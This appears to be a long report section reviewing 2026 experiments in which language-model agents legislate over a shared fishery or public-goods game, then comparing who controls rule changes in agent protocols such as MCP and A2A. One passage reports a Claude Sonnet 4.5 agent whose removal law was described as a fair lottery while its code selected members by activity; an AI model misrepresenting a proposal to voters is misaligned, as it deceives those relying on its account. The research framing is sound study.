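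GovSim's agents could make promises but not binding rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) introduced GovSim-SelfGovern, a version in which agents can legislate. Five agents share the lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish a round. An agent that catches too few draws on its savings. If those run out, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

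The fish left after each catch double, up to the lake's capacity. If S is the stock, H the group's total catch and C the next round's capacity, the next round begins with

min(C, 2(S − H)) fish.

A full lake with a capacity of 100 can therefore supply 50 fish a round indefinitely. If the group catches 60, the remaining 40 grow to 80. A second catch of 60 leaves 20, which grow to 40, and the third catch empties the lake.

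After fishing, the agents discuss what to do, and each may propose a law by writing a short computer program. A law can limit catches, change the penalty for exceeding a limit, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or remove a member from the game. Software first runs the proposal on a copy of the game and rejects it if it breaks a basic rule, for example by creating fish from nothing. The agent that proposed it then has two chances to repair it. Voters see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round until the agents amend or repeal it.

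In Ostrom's terms, the agents could change the operational rules but not the collective-choice rules, because Rehm fixed the voting procedure himself. He also barred any catch limit that would leave a member with less than it needed to survive. A group short of fish therefore could not lower everyone's limit below that amount, and had to draw on savings, remove a member or let one starve.

Rehm tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, none of them among the strongest available in September 2026. The five agents in each game ran on the same model. Each model played five games under each condition, for a total of 40 games per condition.

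### Abundance and scarcity

Rehm's main measure counts a game as a success if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves. Expelled members don't count as starved, so a group could expel four of its five members and still succeed.

| Setting | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch per round (five agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
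| Duress | Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, 30 of the 40 games with laws succeeded, compared with 21 of the 40 without. Rehm matched each game with laws to one without that had the same model and random seed. In 12 pairs only the game with laws succeeded, and in three only the game without laws did. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5 per cent of the time (p = 0.035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises p to 0.211. The result is encouraging but could still be due to chance.

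Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for almost half of the net gain. Without laws, its groups lasted an average of 2.6 rounds and never succeeded, but with laws they succeeded four times out of five. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time with or without laws. Mistral Small 4 succeeded three times without laws but only once with them. Laws seem most useful to agents that overfish when restrained only by promises.

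Laws did not help significantly when fish were scarce. In the duress setting, early surpluses were just enough to cover the later shortfall if the group planned ahead. In the fatal setting, the lake could feed four agents but not five. Rehm tried three changes to the fatal setting to find out what was going wrong.

| Arrangement under fatal scarcity | Success | Average members left after 12 rounds |
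|---|---|---|
| No laws | 0% | 0.45 |
| Laws by majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
| One agent decides alone | 15.0% | 0.47 |
| Majority vote, with 100 units in the treasury | 27.5% | 1.40 |

Extended reasoning, where a model works through a problem at length before answering, helped as much as a full treasury by the main measure. But all 11 successful groups with extended reasoning had removed members, while 10 of the 11 successful groups with a treasury kept all five members. The treasury held more than enough to cover a shortfall of 7 fish a round for the whole game, but the agents had to pass a law to share it out, and most groups failed.

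The improvement from 2.5 to 15 per cent when one agent decided alone, without a vote, could be due to chance (p = 0.062). Agents deciding alone also passed fewer laws, 3.27 per game against 3.73 under majority vote and 10.62 with extended reasoning. The comparison can't separate the effect of one-agent rule from the effect of passing fewer laws.

### The laws that agents proposed and passed

In the ordinary games with majority voting, the agents voted on 2,171 valid proposals and passed 531. Their willingness to pass a law depended heavily on its type.

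| Type of law | Proposed | Passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on catches | 1,012 | 358 | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 641 | 150 | 23.4% |
| Removal, with a member named on the ballot | 366 | 6 | 1.6% |
| Removal, with nobody named on the ballot | 98 | 7 | 7.1% |
| Other | 54 | 10 | 18.5% |

Rehm correctly concludes that the obstacle was the vote, not a lack of ideas, since agents often proposed removals but almost never passed them. Many of these rejections were sensible, however. A quarter of the removal laws that named a member came up under abundance, when nobody needed to leave. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 such laws would have removed two or more members at once. Removing one would have been enough if the lake was well stocked, though a depleted lake might have required more.

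Only one of those 91 laws passed. Written by a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, it removed four of the five members, including its author. It passed by three votes to two, with three of the removed members voting for it and the only member it spared voting against. The program was described as a fair lottery, but its code picked members by how long they had been active. The last agent reached round 12 without starving, so the game counts as a success.

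Agents also voted in their own interest. They nearly always wrote removal laws as general criteria, and found out whom a law would remove only when the software tested it. Under fatal scarcity, agents without extended reasoning voted 66 per cent of the time for a removal law they had written if it would remove only other agents, but 19 per cent of the time if they themselves would be removed.

Early removals seemed to work better. All seven groups that first removed a member in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until round 6 or later. The samples are very small, and groups organised enough to act early may have been likely to survive anyway.

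### One removal law on several ballots

To study the vote itself, Rehm took a conservation law that Mistral Small 4 had written during a game. When the stock is low, the law limits catches and removes any member who can't get enough to live on. He varied the stock level that triggers the law and put the versions to agents from all eight models in 2,382 separate votes.

In one version, the law took effect immediately, and the ballot named the member the law would remove. In that version, 8.3 per cent of votes were in favour. In another, the law took effect only if the stock fell to 10 fish or fewer, so the ballot listed no immediate effects. Support rose to 54.7 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the immediate version all 60 times and approved the deferred one all 60 times. Seven of the eight models supported the deferred version more often, while GPT-5.4 Nano rejected both almost every time.

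Rehm also tested matching laws that protected the same member instead of removing him. These received 60.1 per cent support when they took effect immediately and 63.0 per cent when deferred. Removing the member rather than protecting him therefore lowered support by about 52 percentage points when the law took effect immediately, but by only about 8 points when it was deferred.

The one-sentence summary mentioned the removal, and two thirds of those voting on the deferred version referred to it in their stated reasons, so the voters had not simply missed it. Adding a truthful line that named the future victim reduced support for the deferred law from 54.7 to 32.6 per cent, still far above 8.3 per cent.

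But the immediate and deferred laws differ in effect as well as in how they look on a ballot. A removal that depends on a deeper crisis may never happen. In the live games, agents passed 66 such laws, and anyone was later removed in only 24 of those games. A voter might reasonably accept a last resort for a severe shortage and still refuse to expel a neighbour today. Valencia's irrigators likewise agreed in advance which crops would get water first in an extraordinary drought.

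A follow-up experiment with 1,913 usable votes separated the timing of the removal from the naming of the victim.

| When the removal happens | Support if the ballot names the member | Support if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Only if the stock falls to 10 or fewer | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Most of the original gap comes from timing, which is a real difference between the laws. Leaving out the name added 22 points to support for the deferred law and about 6 to support for the immediate one. The name mattered mainly to the agent at risk. When the ballot named the voter as the future victim, support for the deferred law fell from 53.8 to 15.3 per cent, but when it named another agent, support fell only from 56.1 to 50.6. Voters could have worked out who was at risk without a name, because the ballot also showed which agent was catching too little.

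Presentation had its clearest effect on the deferred law. When agents saw a one-sentence summary of it, 74.3 per cent of votes were in favour, compared with 35.4 per cent when they saw the full program instead. Support for the immediate law also fell, from 12.3 to 4.2 per cent, as did support for the laws that protected a member. Agents may be more cautious about code than about a summary.

All these votes concern one law, and the models differed widely. If each model counts as a single observation, none of the differences in the follow-up is statistically significant after correction, so they may not hold for a different set of models.

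### One sentence in the instructions

In another set of 5,760 votes, Rehm kept the law and the question fixed and added short notes to the agents' instructions. The law permanently removed one named member. Under fatal scarcity, agents approved their own removal 34 per cent of the time with no note, 91 per cent with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent with a note telling them to put their own survival first.

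The note about duty also included praise for hard decisions and a promise that sacrifice would be rewarded, so an appeal to duty alone may have a smaller effect. Even so, a small change in the instructions could make agents that were almost certain to refuse almost certain to consent. An operator who could edit its agents' instructions before a vote could largely decide how they voted.

The agents gave more weight to procedure than to harm. Support for removing another member fell by 10 points when agents were told that the removed member would not survive, and by 28 points when they were told that removal required a recorded violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The proposed law met none of these conditions, so agents that rejected it were partly just applying the rule they had been given. Across all the notes, agents reported an ethical concern in more than 90 per cent of votes,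 whichever way they voted, so asking a model whether it sees a moral problem reveals little about what it will approve.

### Rules from a vote and rules from a search

An outside program can also search for good rules and impose the best ones it finds. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared this method with self-government in 180 simulated games. Each game had six agents running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and removed the lowest-ranked one every ten turns.

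In the first game, agents on a grid gathered materials for building projects and could attack or rob one another. In the second, a public goods game, they divided tokens between themselves and a shared pool. In the third, they traded goods without knowing what the others needed.

Some groups had no rules beyond those of the game. Others began with a blank rulebook and voted every ten turns on amendments that any agent could propose. A third set received rules from an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly revised a rulebook and kept the versions that scored well in trial games.

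In the public goods game, each agent received 10 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute to a shared pool. The game multiplied the tokens in the pool by m and divided them equally among the agents. With six agents and m = 1.5, each contributed token became 1.5 tokens for the group but returned only 1.5/6 = 0.25 to its contributor. Each agent earned 15 tokens if all contributed everything and 10 if nobody contributed anything, but each did better by keeping its own tokens. At m = 0.75, full contribution earned each agent only 7.5, so contributing harmed the group as well as the contributor.

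The researchers scored each game as

0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C,

where P is productivity, V the share of agents still in the game at the end and C the level of conflict. The table gives the average of ten games for each entry. The game at m = 1.5 appears twice because they ran it again when testing other multipliers.

| Game | No rules | Voted rules | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
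| Public goods, m = 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, m = 1.5, second set | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| Public goods, m = 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, m = 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The search produced the best rules for the grid and for the original public goods game. Voting beat having no rules in the public goods game. Its average advantage was larger on the grid, but scores there varied so much from game to game that this advantage could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Neither method made a significant difference in trading, where a good decision depends on what a particular partner wants.

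At a multiplier of m = 0.75, the rules from the search went from best to worst because they still required every agent to contribute all 10 tokens, which now made the group poorer. Agents that voted knew the current multiplier, and their rules did better. This supports Ostrom's argument that rules need revision when conditions change. However, the researchers did not run the search again at the new multiplier, so the result doesn't show that voters revise rules better than a search would.

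The score also does not show how the groups' wealth changed. Productivity in the public goods game is average wealth divided by what full contribution would have earned, so a group that always contributes everything gets the same productivity score at any multiplier. The search's score barely changed when m fell from 1.5 to 0.75, but its groups ended with roughly half as many tokens.

Several features of the comparison favoured the search. Its instructions contained the scoring formula, while the voters were asked only to improve such things as stability, cooperation and survival. No rule could change V, which was always zero on the grid and one third in the other games, so trying to keep more members alive added nothing to the score. The search had 30 rounds of revision, while voters had four or eight ballots per game and no debate before voting. For each game, the researchers also selected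 the evolved rulebook that scored best on the same ten random seeds they used in the main comparison. The results show that a search with a clear target can find effective rules, but they are weaker evidence of how well agents govern themselves.

### Penalties without enforcement

Niranjani and colleagues report that no group of voting agents ever proposed punishment, and attribute this to a reluctance to punish their own members. By punishment they mean only that an agent gives up some of its own payoff to reduce another's. In the public goods game, an agent could spend one token to take three from another agent. The search produced a rule that agents should do this to anyone who contributed less than 10. The voting agents never adopted such a rule in any of their 30 games.

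But the final rulebooks did contain some kind of administrative penalty in 29 of the 30 games, and a minimum contribution in 27. One public goods rulebook required players to contribute at least 1 per cent of their wealth, with any shortfall to be deducted automatically. No software made the deduction. The rule was only text in the agents' instructions, and each agent could decide whether to follow it.

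The agents were therefore willing to penalise each other but assumed that somebody else would carry out the penalties. For Rehm's agents that assumption was correct, because the software took back anything an agent caught above its limit. Catch limits were also the laws they passed most often. The two studies differ in models and games, but together they suggest that agents will accept sanctions on themselves when software enforces the sanctions and they fall short of expulsion.

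It is also unclear whether punishment explains the search's success. Its rulebook also required agents to contribute everything, and they nearly always did, so there was almost nobody to punish. The appendix defines the conflict score for this game as the share of tokens spent on punishment, and that score was zero in every run. The threat of punishment might still have mattered, but testing this would require running the same rulebook without the punishment rule.

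When m = 1, contributions neither create nor destroy tokens, so every group should finish equally rich. Yet by the published productivity figures, groups without rules finished about 13 per cent poorer than groups with rules from the search. Punishment could account for the missing tokens, but that would be hard to reconcile with a conflict score of zero. Some of the search's apparent advantage may come from preventing this loss rather than from greater cooperation.

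### Other experiments with binding votes

In *Behavior in Silico*, Dante repeated the experiment by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner with language models in place of students, and reports reproducing its central results. In the original, groups that talked and then chose their own fines did best. The replication is some evidence that agents and people respond alike to the same institutions. But the 1992 article is famous, and the models' training data probably included descriptions of it. The models may be partly repeating the students' published results, so a new game with unfamiliar payoffs would be a stronger test.

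Agents can also vote on how to apply a rule they had no part in writing. In the fishing game of *Restitution Over Deterrence*, one greedy outsider was enough to empty the lake within two or three rounds, despite social pressure. The researchers then let the agents return an offender's catch to the lake immediately by majority vote. Results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. In Ostrom's terms, these agents acted as judges, so the experiment supports binding enforcement by the members but doesn't test whether they could have designed the procedure.

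*M3-BENCH* (2026), a collection of tests for language models, gives agents a more limited choice of rules. Five agents vote on a minimum contribution of 0, 2 or 4 tokens and on how much damage a punishment does, then play under the rules they chose. Having only nine possible combinations makes it easier to compare groups and to detect a coalition that chooses rules for its own benefit, but the test can't show whether agents would think of a good rule that isn't on the list.

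Agents may need rules of some kind even as models improve. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently chose the selfish option in one-off dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. But Rehm's agents did better with extended reasoning under fatal scarcity. Reasoning may help an agent see both that it gains from cheating and that a binding law would stop others from doing so.

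### How the agents compare with people

Unlike the human experiments, none of these studies of agents separates the effect of a rule from the effect of having chosen it. Rehm compared groups that could pass laws with groups that could not, so the gain under abundance may show only that enforceable catch limits work. Niranjani and colleagues compared rules adopted by vote with different rules produced by a search, so the rules differed in content as well as origin.

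A researcher could easily run the missing experiment by taking the laws one group passed and imposing them at the same moments on another group with the same model and starting conditions. The agents would need to be able to disobey, because choosing a law cannot improve compliance if software already enforces it perfectly. If the agents behaved like the students at Brown, those that had voted for a law would obey it more often than those that had it imposed on them.

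Agents and people do resemble each other in some ways. At Brown, 53 per cent of students voted for the fine, and almost every group of voting agents adopted some penalty. The agents also protected their own interests when they could see who would lose. When the ballot for the deferred law named nobody, their support was the same whether they or someone else was likely to be harmed. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to behave in much the same way when choosing general rules before they know whom a decision will harm.

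The agents in *Internal vs. External* paid far less attention to monitoring than the irrigators of Castellón, whose guards watched them constantly. The agents wrote detailed schedules of penalties and bonuses, but no part of the simulation could enforce them, which people in a village would soon have noticed.

Human communities can also respond to scarcity in ways that Rehm's game excludes. Irrigators can ration water, plant less or let each field go a little dry. Rehm's agents could not share hardship in this way, so their difficulty in agreeing on whom to remove does not predict how agents would handle an ordinary shortage of computing capacity. In such a shortage, every operator's request quota could be cut by 10 per cent without removing anyone.

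### From five agents to a working network

All these experiments used small groups of similar agents, and in Rehm's, each group consisted of copies of one model. If the errors of such copies have a correlation of 0.5, five copies provide about as much information as 1.7 independent voters. A mixed group might have caught mistakes that the copies all missed, or it might have found it harder to agree.

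Members of real networks also differ in power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* points out that researchers usually study users with equal rights and influence, while in practice a few users often control much of the resource and the rules. In the hypothetical network, operator A has 600 agents and operator F has 20. No experiment here shows how agents would make rules if one member could outvote everyone else, or if the company hosting the service could ignore the result.

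The simulated agents also voted only on their own behalf. They had no operators, no customers and no equivalent of the 5,000 people on record, so a law that helped the five members could not harm anyone outside the group. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that people should have a say in the values built into agents' institutions as long as people bear the consequences. An agent society could score perfectly in GovSim without giving people that say.

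The games make the resource unusually easy to understand. Rehm told his agents how fast the fish reproduce and how much each member needs. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation without explicit rewards, in which agents copy successful neighbours and punish those who break norms. This is closer to conditions in a village, where people must work out from experience whether the resource is declining. Operators in a real network would have request logs, but might not know how rivals would respond to a new quota.

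A network would have to decide what it counts as success before using any of these results. By Rehm's main measure, a group that expelled four members did as well as one that kept everyone. The public goods score barely changed when wealth halved. An outside optimiser given a poor measure will find rules that score well on it, and the people whose interests the measure omits may learn of the mistake only after the rules take effect.

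The findings about ballots are the easiest to apply, because any network that holds votes has to decide what voters see. Suppose the operators consider a rule that the operator with the most agents loses access for a day if demand exceeds 200,000 requests an hour. Last week demand never rose above 150,000, so a test on last week's log would show no effect on anyone. But if demand did exceed 200,000, A would almost certainly lose access, and its customers would lose their service.

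The network could test each proposal under normal conditions and a severe shortage, and list on the ballot whom it would affect in each case. It could also attach the full text and have someone other than the proposer write the summary. Rehm's agents changed their votes substantially when they saw a name or the program itself, so whoever designs the ballot has some of the power of a chair who sets the agenda. The operators should therefore agree on a standard ballot before they know which proposals will come up.

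## Who can change the rules of agent networks today

Rehm's agents could vote on catch limits, but Rehm set the voting procedure. In most working agent networks, someone holds the same power, such as a company's managers, a committee of engineers or firms that pay for board seats. The bodies that maintain protocols, the technical standards agents use to exchange messages with tools and each other, also hold a large share of it. Several of these bodies publish their procedures, so outsiders can at least find out who decides.

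### One organisation, a federation or an open environment

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts networks by how much governance their agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and agree on its rules. In an open environment, agents work over public infrastructure that has no central authority. The report uses these categories to identify who can act on a risk, but they also help show where somebody can change a rule.

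When one organisation runs an agent network, its management decides whether to change the rules. An insurer that processes claims with its own agents, for example, can change their approval rules in an afternoon. Its customers and staff have a say only if a law, a contract or the insurer's own constitution gives them one.

In a federation, the amendment clause of the shared agreement sets out who can change the rules. The hypothetical network is a federation if the six operators have an agreement that binds the company hosting the service. If the host can rewrite the terms whenever it likes, the operators are really its customers, and rules change as they would in a network run by a single organisation, even though six firms own the agents.

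Companies also disagree about whose rules apply. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over Comet, an agent that shopped on Amazon's site for its users. According to Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Amazon alleged that Comet posed as an ordinary Chrome browser, while Perplexity called Comet the user's authorised representative. Chaffer proposes that users decide on whose behalf an agent acts and platforms decide where it may act. Under that compromise, Amazon could still change its rules for admitting agents on its own. Shoppers whose agents were shut out could complain or shop elsewhere, but they would have no vote on the rules.

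In an open environment, the rules are spread across several sources, such as protocols, registries' listing policies, websites' terms and the law, and a change to one reaches only the agents that come under it. For example, people run the agent software OpenClaw independently, download new skills for it from a public registry called ClawHub, and can let their agents post on Moltbook, a social network for agents. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports that Moltbook had more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 90,700 were active in the period studied.

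Ruan compared the OpenClaw ecosystem with a checklist of 64 functions drawn from a sociological theory of what every society needs. He found public evidence for at most 19 per cent of them, or between 17 and 30 per cent under different assumptions, and no coordination among the institutions that did exist. The percentage depends on the checklist, and Ruan, a co-designer of AgentCity, has an interest in finding a gap that new institutions could fill. But the failures he lists are concrete, including 1,184 malicious skills and a breach that exposed 1.5 million access tokens belonging to Moltbook agents. A person harmed by such a failure first has to work out which of several bodies, if any, could change the relevant rule.

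One agent can come under all three arrangements at once. For example, a travel company alone sets its booking agent's instructions, but the agent talks to airlines' agents through a jointly governed protocol and reads websites whose owners have never agreed to any shared rules.

### A ladder of maintainers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, is governed through a hierarchy. Contributors suggest changes, and maintainers look after particular parts of the project. Above them, six Core Maintainers steer the specification and vote on proposals every two weeks. Two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. The project calls their role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a common phrase in open-source software.

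Seats in the Model Context Protocol project belong to individuals, with no term limits, and none are reserved for companies. According to the project's description of its roles, a person becomes a maintainer after at least six months as a member, and a Core Maintainer by invitation after sustained work. Only the founders and their successors can be Lead Maintainers. The Agent Client Protocol, another agent standard, has a similar hierarchy, in which two lead core maintainers make the final decisions.

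Anyone can still propose a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but the route to formal review has become narrower. When MCP introduced formal proposals in July 2025, anyone could submit one, and maintainers chose which to sponsor (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The project's current *SEP Guidelines* require a proposal to have a working group's sponsorship before formal review. Core Maintainers can sponsor a proposal themselves but generally won't. The project closes a draft that has no sponsor after 180 days, though the author can revive it by finding one. Each working group and its leaders also need sponsorship, from either two Core Maintainers or one Lead Maintainer.

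Suppose one of the 5,000 people on record in the hypothetical network wants MCP to include a standard label that means "delete this record after use". She would have to persuade a working group, in its chat channel or at a meeting, and then write a detailed specification. The guidelines also require a working prototype. If she wasn't a member of the project's organisation on GitHub, where it keeps its files, someone from the working group would have to submit the proposal for her. The Core Maintainers would then decide, partly by whether her idea fitted their roadmap. If they accepted it, somebody would have to write a test that software must pass to comply.

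No rule excludes her, and most of these requirements make sense for software that many companies will run. But she would probably need a programmer and several free months to reach a vote, and she has no part in that vote. Her position resembles the consultative participation that Agarwal found among women in forestry groups.

### Seats for companies

MCP belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. Platinum members pay $370,000, or $350,000 if they already belong to the Linux Foundation. Gold members pay $220,000 or $200,000 on the same terms. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $95,000, depending on their size and whether they already belong to the Linux Foundation. Associate members have no vote and no representation on the board.

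Each Platinum member of the Agentic AI Foundation has a guaranteed seat on its governing board. The foundation's membership page lists all eight Platinum memberships as "Not Available". The same eight companies each have a representative on the technical committee, which reviews projects that want to join, according to the foundation's account of its first months. By May 2026 the foundation had 190 member organisations (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The new associates included universities and Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, so an organisation that speaks for ordinary users had joined but could not vote.

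In an email exchange with Joshua Cornejo (2025) on a mailing list about web agents, Melvin Carvalho said this looked like "a pay for access model". That is a fair description of the board, which deals with strategy, the budget and the admission of projects, but less so of MCP, where a Platinum membership doesn't buy a vote on the specification. Still, decisions about the specification aren't completely separate from the interests of companies. Clare Liguori, whom the Model Context Protocol (2026) announced as a Core Maintainer in April, works on tools for agents at Amazon Web Services. She holds the seat as an individual, but her employer has an obvious interest in how she votes.

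The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. The seats on its steering committee openly belong to eight companies: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Each company appoints one employee and can replace that person at any time. Anyone may contribute code or documents, and the committee intends its meetings to be public, but only its members vote.

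Each member has one vote, and half of them make a quorum. If only four of the eight attend a meeting, three votes are enough for most decisions. An electronic vote outside a meeting needs five. The committee also decides how to fill its own seats in future, so the eight companies can decide whether anyone else will ever have a vote. The governance file calls for a "steady state" arrangement, by election or some other method, 18 months after the project began, but the committee can choose a different date. Counting from Google's launch of the protocol in April 2025, the 18 months end in October 2026.

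A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, and the news site Forkast reported that A2A and MCP would keep separate steering committees. The foundation's announcement, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), argues that more than 150 organisations, including direct competitors, will cooperate only if no single participant is in control. Eight companies with one vote each meet that condition, but the protocol also affects companies and people outside that group. According to the announcement, Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant and the apps on its devices, and Tencent's WeChat is adopting it so that people can send messages and make calls through an assistant. Neither company is among the eight, and the people who use these assistants are even further from having a vote.

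### Stakeholder categories and a constitution in code

By contrast, the Decentralized Social Networking Protocol (DSNP) lets anyone join its governance group by registering under a stakeholder category and signing an agreement. The Project Liberty Institute, which looks after the protocol, spent a year consulting more than 100 people, with meetings in Taiwan, Geneva, Oslo and the United States. In April 2026 it launched a governance framework that it hopes other projects will copy, including those that build protocols for agents.

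Categories could give standing to people who will never write code, which MCP's ladder does not. As with the Forest Stewardship Council's chambers, their effect would depend on how the charter divides votes among them. DSNP is still in what it calls a bootstrap phase, in which volunteers test how participation and representation work, so its experience doesn't yet show whether a category of ordinary users could outvote a category of companies.

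MoltJournal, the experimental journal for research agents, keeps its rules unusually visible. Törnberg describes a machine-readable constitution with numbered versions and a public log of activities and decisions. An author whose paper was rejected could check which version applied that day and whether the editor had followed it.

Being able to read every version of a constitution doesn't give a person the power to amend it. Törnberg's article describes no procedure for the agents' operators to propose or adopt amendments. That may be reasonable for an experiment, where the researcher has to control the rules to compare them. It would be harder to defend if researchers came to depend on the journal for their careers.

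The arrangements compare as follows.

| | Model Context Protocol | Agentic AI Foundation | A2A | MoltJournal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a change | Anyone who finds a working group to sponsor it | Projects apply to join, and a technical committee reviews them | Any contributor | No procedure described |
| Who decides | Core Maintainers, subject to the Lead Maintainers' veto | Governing board | Committee of eight companies | Presumably the researcher who runs it |
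| How people get seats | Invitation or appointment | Eight Platinum members have one each | Each of eight companies appoints an employee | Editors earn authority by performance |
| What taking part costs | Months of contributions | $5,000 to $370,000 for members with full dues | Time, for contributors | Reviews, which earn the credits needed to submit papers |
| Who can change the governance rules | Lead Maintainers propose, and two thirds of Core Maintainers must agree | Platinum members vote on key governance decisions | The committee chooses how to fill its own seats | No procedure described |
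| Users and outsiders | May comment and contribute, but not vote | Associates may join, but not vote | May contribute and attend meetings, but not vote | Authors may appeal against decisions |

Being a user does not give someone a vote in any of the four. Where outsiders can take part, they can give their views, do some of the work or challenge a decision under the existing rules.

### How one amendment rule came about

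Until December 2025, MCP had no written rules for changing its governance document or for what would happen if one of its two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, left. *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) proposed both sets of rules. Soria Parra also sponsored the proposal, which made him responsible for moving it through review.

Under his rules, only Lead Maintainers may propose an amendment to the governance document. They must give their reasons and the exact wording, then allow at least five days for comment. The amendment passes if two thirds of all Core Maintainers support it in a recorded vote.

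Soria Parra considered letting any maintainer propose amendments, but thought this could make the governance unstable. He rejected a 30-day comment period as excessive and argued that five days would cover at least one meeting of the Core Maintainers. But they meet every two weeks, so a five-day period could open and close between two meetings, before most people who use the protocol had heard of the proposal.

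The Model Context Protocol project needed a way to adopt its first rule about adopting rules, which is a small version of the regress that Miller describes. It used the ordinary process for enhancement proposals, in which the Core Maintainers decide. The proposal now has the status "Final", and the project's guidelines require all amendments of the governance document to follow it. The published text includes no record of the vote that adopted the proposal, although it requires one for every later amendment.

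To pass an amendment under this procedure, the two Lead Maintainers need the votes of at least four of the six other Core Maintainers, whether or not their own votes count towards the required two thirds. Any three of the six can therefore block an amendment. But the Lead Maintainers, who propose amendments, can also remove and appoint the Core Maintainers who vote on them. In a serious dispute, that power could matter more than the two-thirds threshold.

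Spahr-Summers has since moved to emeritus status, and in April 2026 Soria Parra announced that Den Delimarsky was joining him as a Lead Maintainer. Under the succession rule, if one of the two Lead Maintainers leaves, the other appoints the successor. Contributors had no vote on the choice, although a Lead Maintainer can veto their work. Soria Parra had considered an open election but rejected it as slow and disruptive.

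In Ostrom's terms, the specification consists of operational rules, and the governance document is mostly collective-choice rules. Soria Parra's procedure for amending that document is a constitutional rule. Fewer people can start a change at each higher level. Anyone can draft a new message format, but only two people can propose a different way of choosing Core Maintainers. At a further level, LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that legally houses MCP, must also approve changes to the governance document.

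### When developers ask the public

AI developers write rules that reach further than a protocol's, because the document a developer used to guide a model's behaviour shapes every agent that runs on that model. Several developers have asked the public what these documents should contain.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles, and later added one, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its commercial models. Also in 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to try out methods for collecting public views. In August 2025, it compared its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, with the opinions of about 1,000 people from different countries, and revised some of the passages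 they disagreed with.

The participants influenced rules that companies later used. But each company chose the questions and the participants, decided which disagreements to act on, and kept the right to undo any change. If everybody surveyed had objected to a passage, OpenAI could have kept it. These exercises were all consultation under the test that separates it from a power to modify the rules.

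A developer could give participants a limited power without giving them control of the whole document. It might promise, for example, that a passage rejected by two thirds of a randomly chosen panel would lapse after six months unless an independent reviewer found that removing it would be dangerous. The company could then overrule the participants only by persuading the reviewer.

### The case for leaving it to the experts

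People who build a protocol can give good reasons for keeping control of it, and the strongest is probably competence. A badly specified message can make thousands of programs fail, and the people who would have to repair them are well placed to foresee the problem. MCP's prototype requirement also filters out ideas that sound sensible but don't work.

Speed matters too, because the software changes quickly and a flaw in a common protocol can expose everyone who uses it. Forkast suggests that bringing A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) under one foundation will help security fixes spread faster, though the gain may be small because the two have separate steering committees. Assessing their own work, MCP's leaders say their governance model held up well through two releases of the specification and a steady rise in proposals. A project that had to hold a vote of all its users on every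 message format would probably not have managed this.

Contributor control can also keep a company from taking over a project. When the Model Context Protocol adopted its governance model, it tied membership to individuals to prevent any single organisation from taking control. One vote per user would be open to the same abuse as one vote per agent, since a company could register as many users as it needed.

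The protocols' licences let dissatisfied users leave and make their own version. Anyone may copy and change MCP's specification, and A2A's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance* lets anyone publish an extension without permission. This restrains the maintainers somewhat, because they would lose influence if large companies left together. It does little for one person or a small firm leaving alone, because nobody else's agents would understand their version.

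These arguments are convincing for message formats, where few outsiders have the knowledge or the wish to vote, but they are much weaker for the governance document. Soria Parra wanted to avoid constant amendment proposals, but a sponsor requirement already deals with that problem for the specification and could do the same for the governance document. If any three Core Maintainers could put an amendment to the vote, two thirds would still have to approve it, and the project would lose neither speed nor technical quality.

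Some technical choices also affect the people who deal with an agent as much as they affect engineers, such as whether the agent must identify the person it acts for or whether a message can carry a request to delete a record. Chaffer complains that companies and courts are now settling such matters, often without meaningful public deliberation. He wants affected groups to take part in both design and oversight, but does not say how much power they should have.

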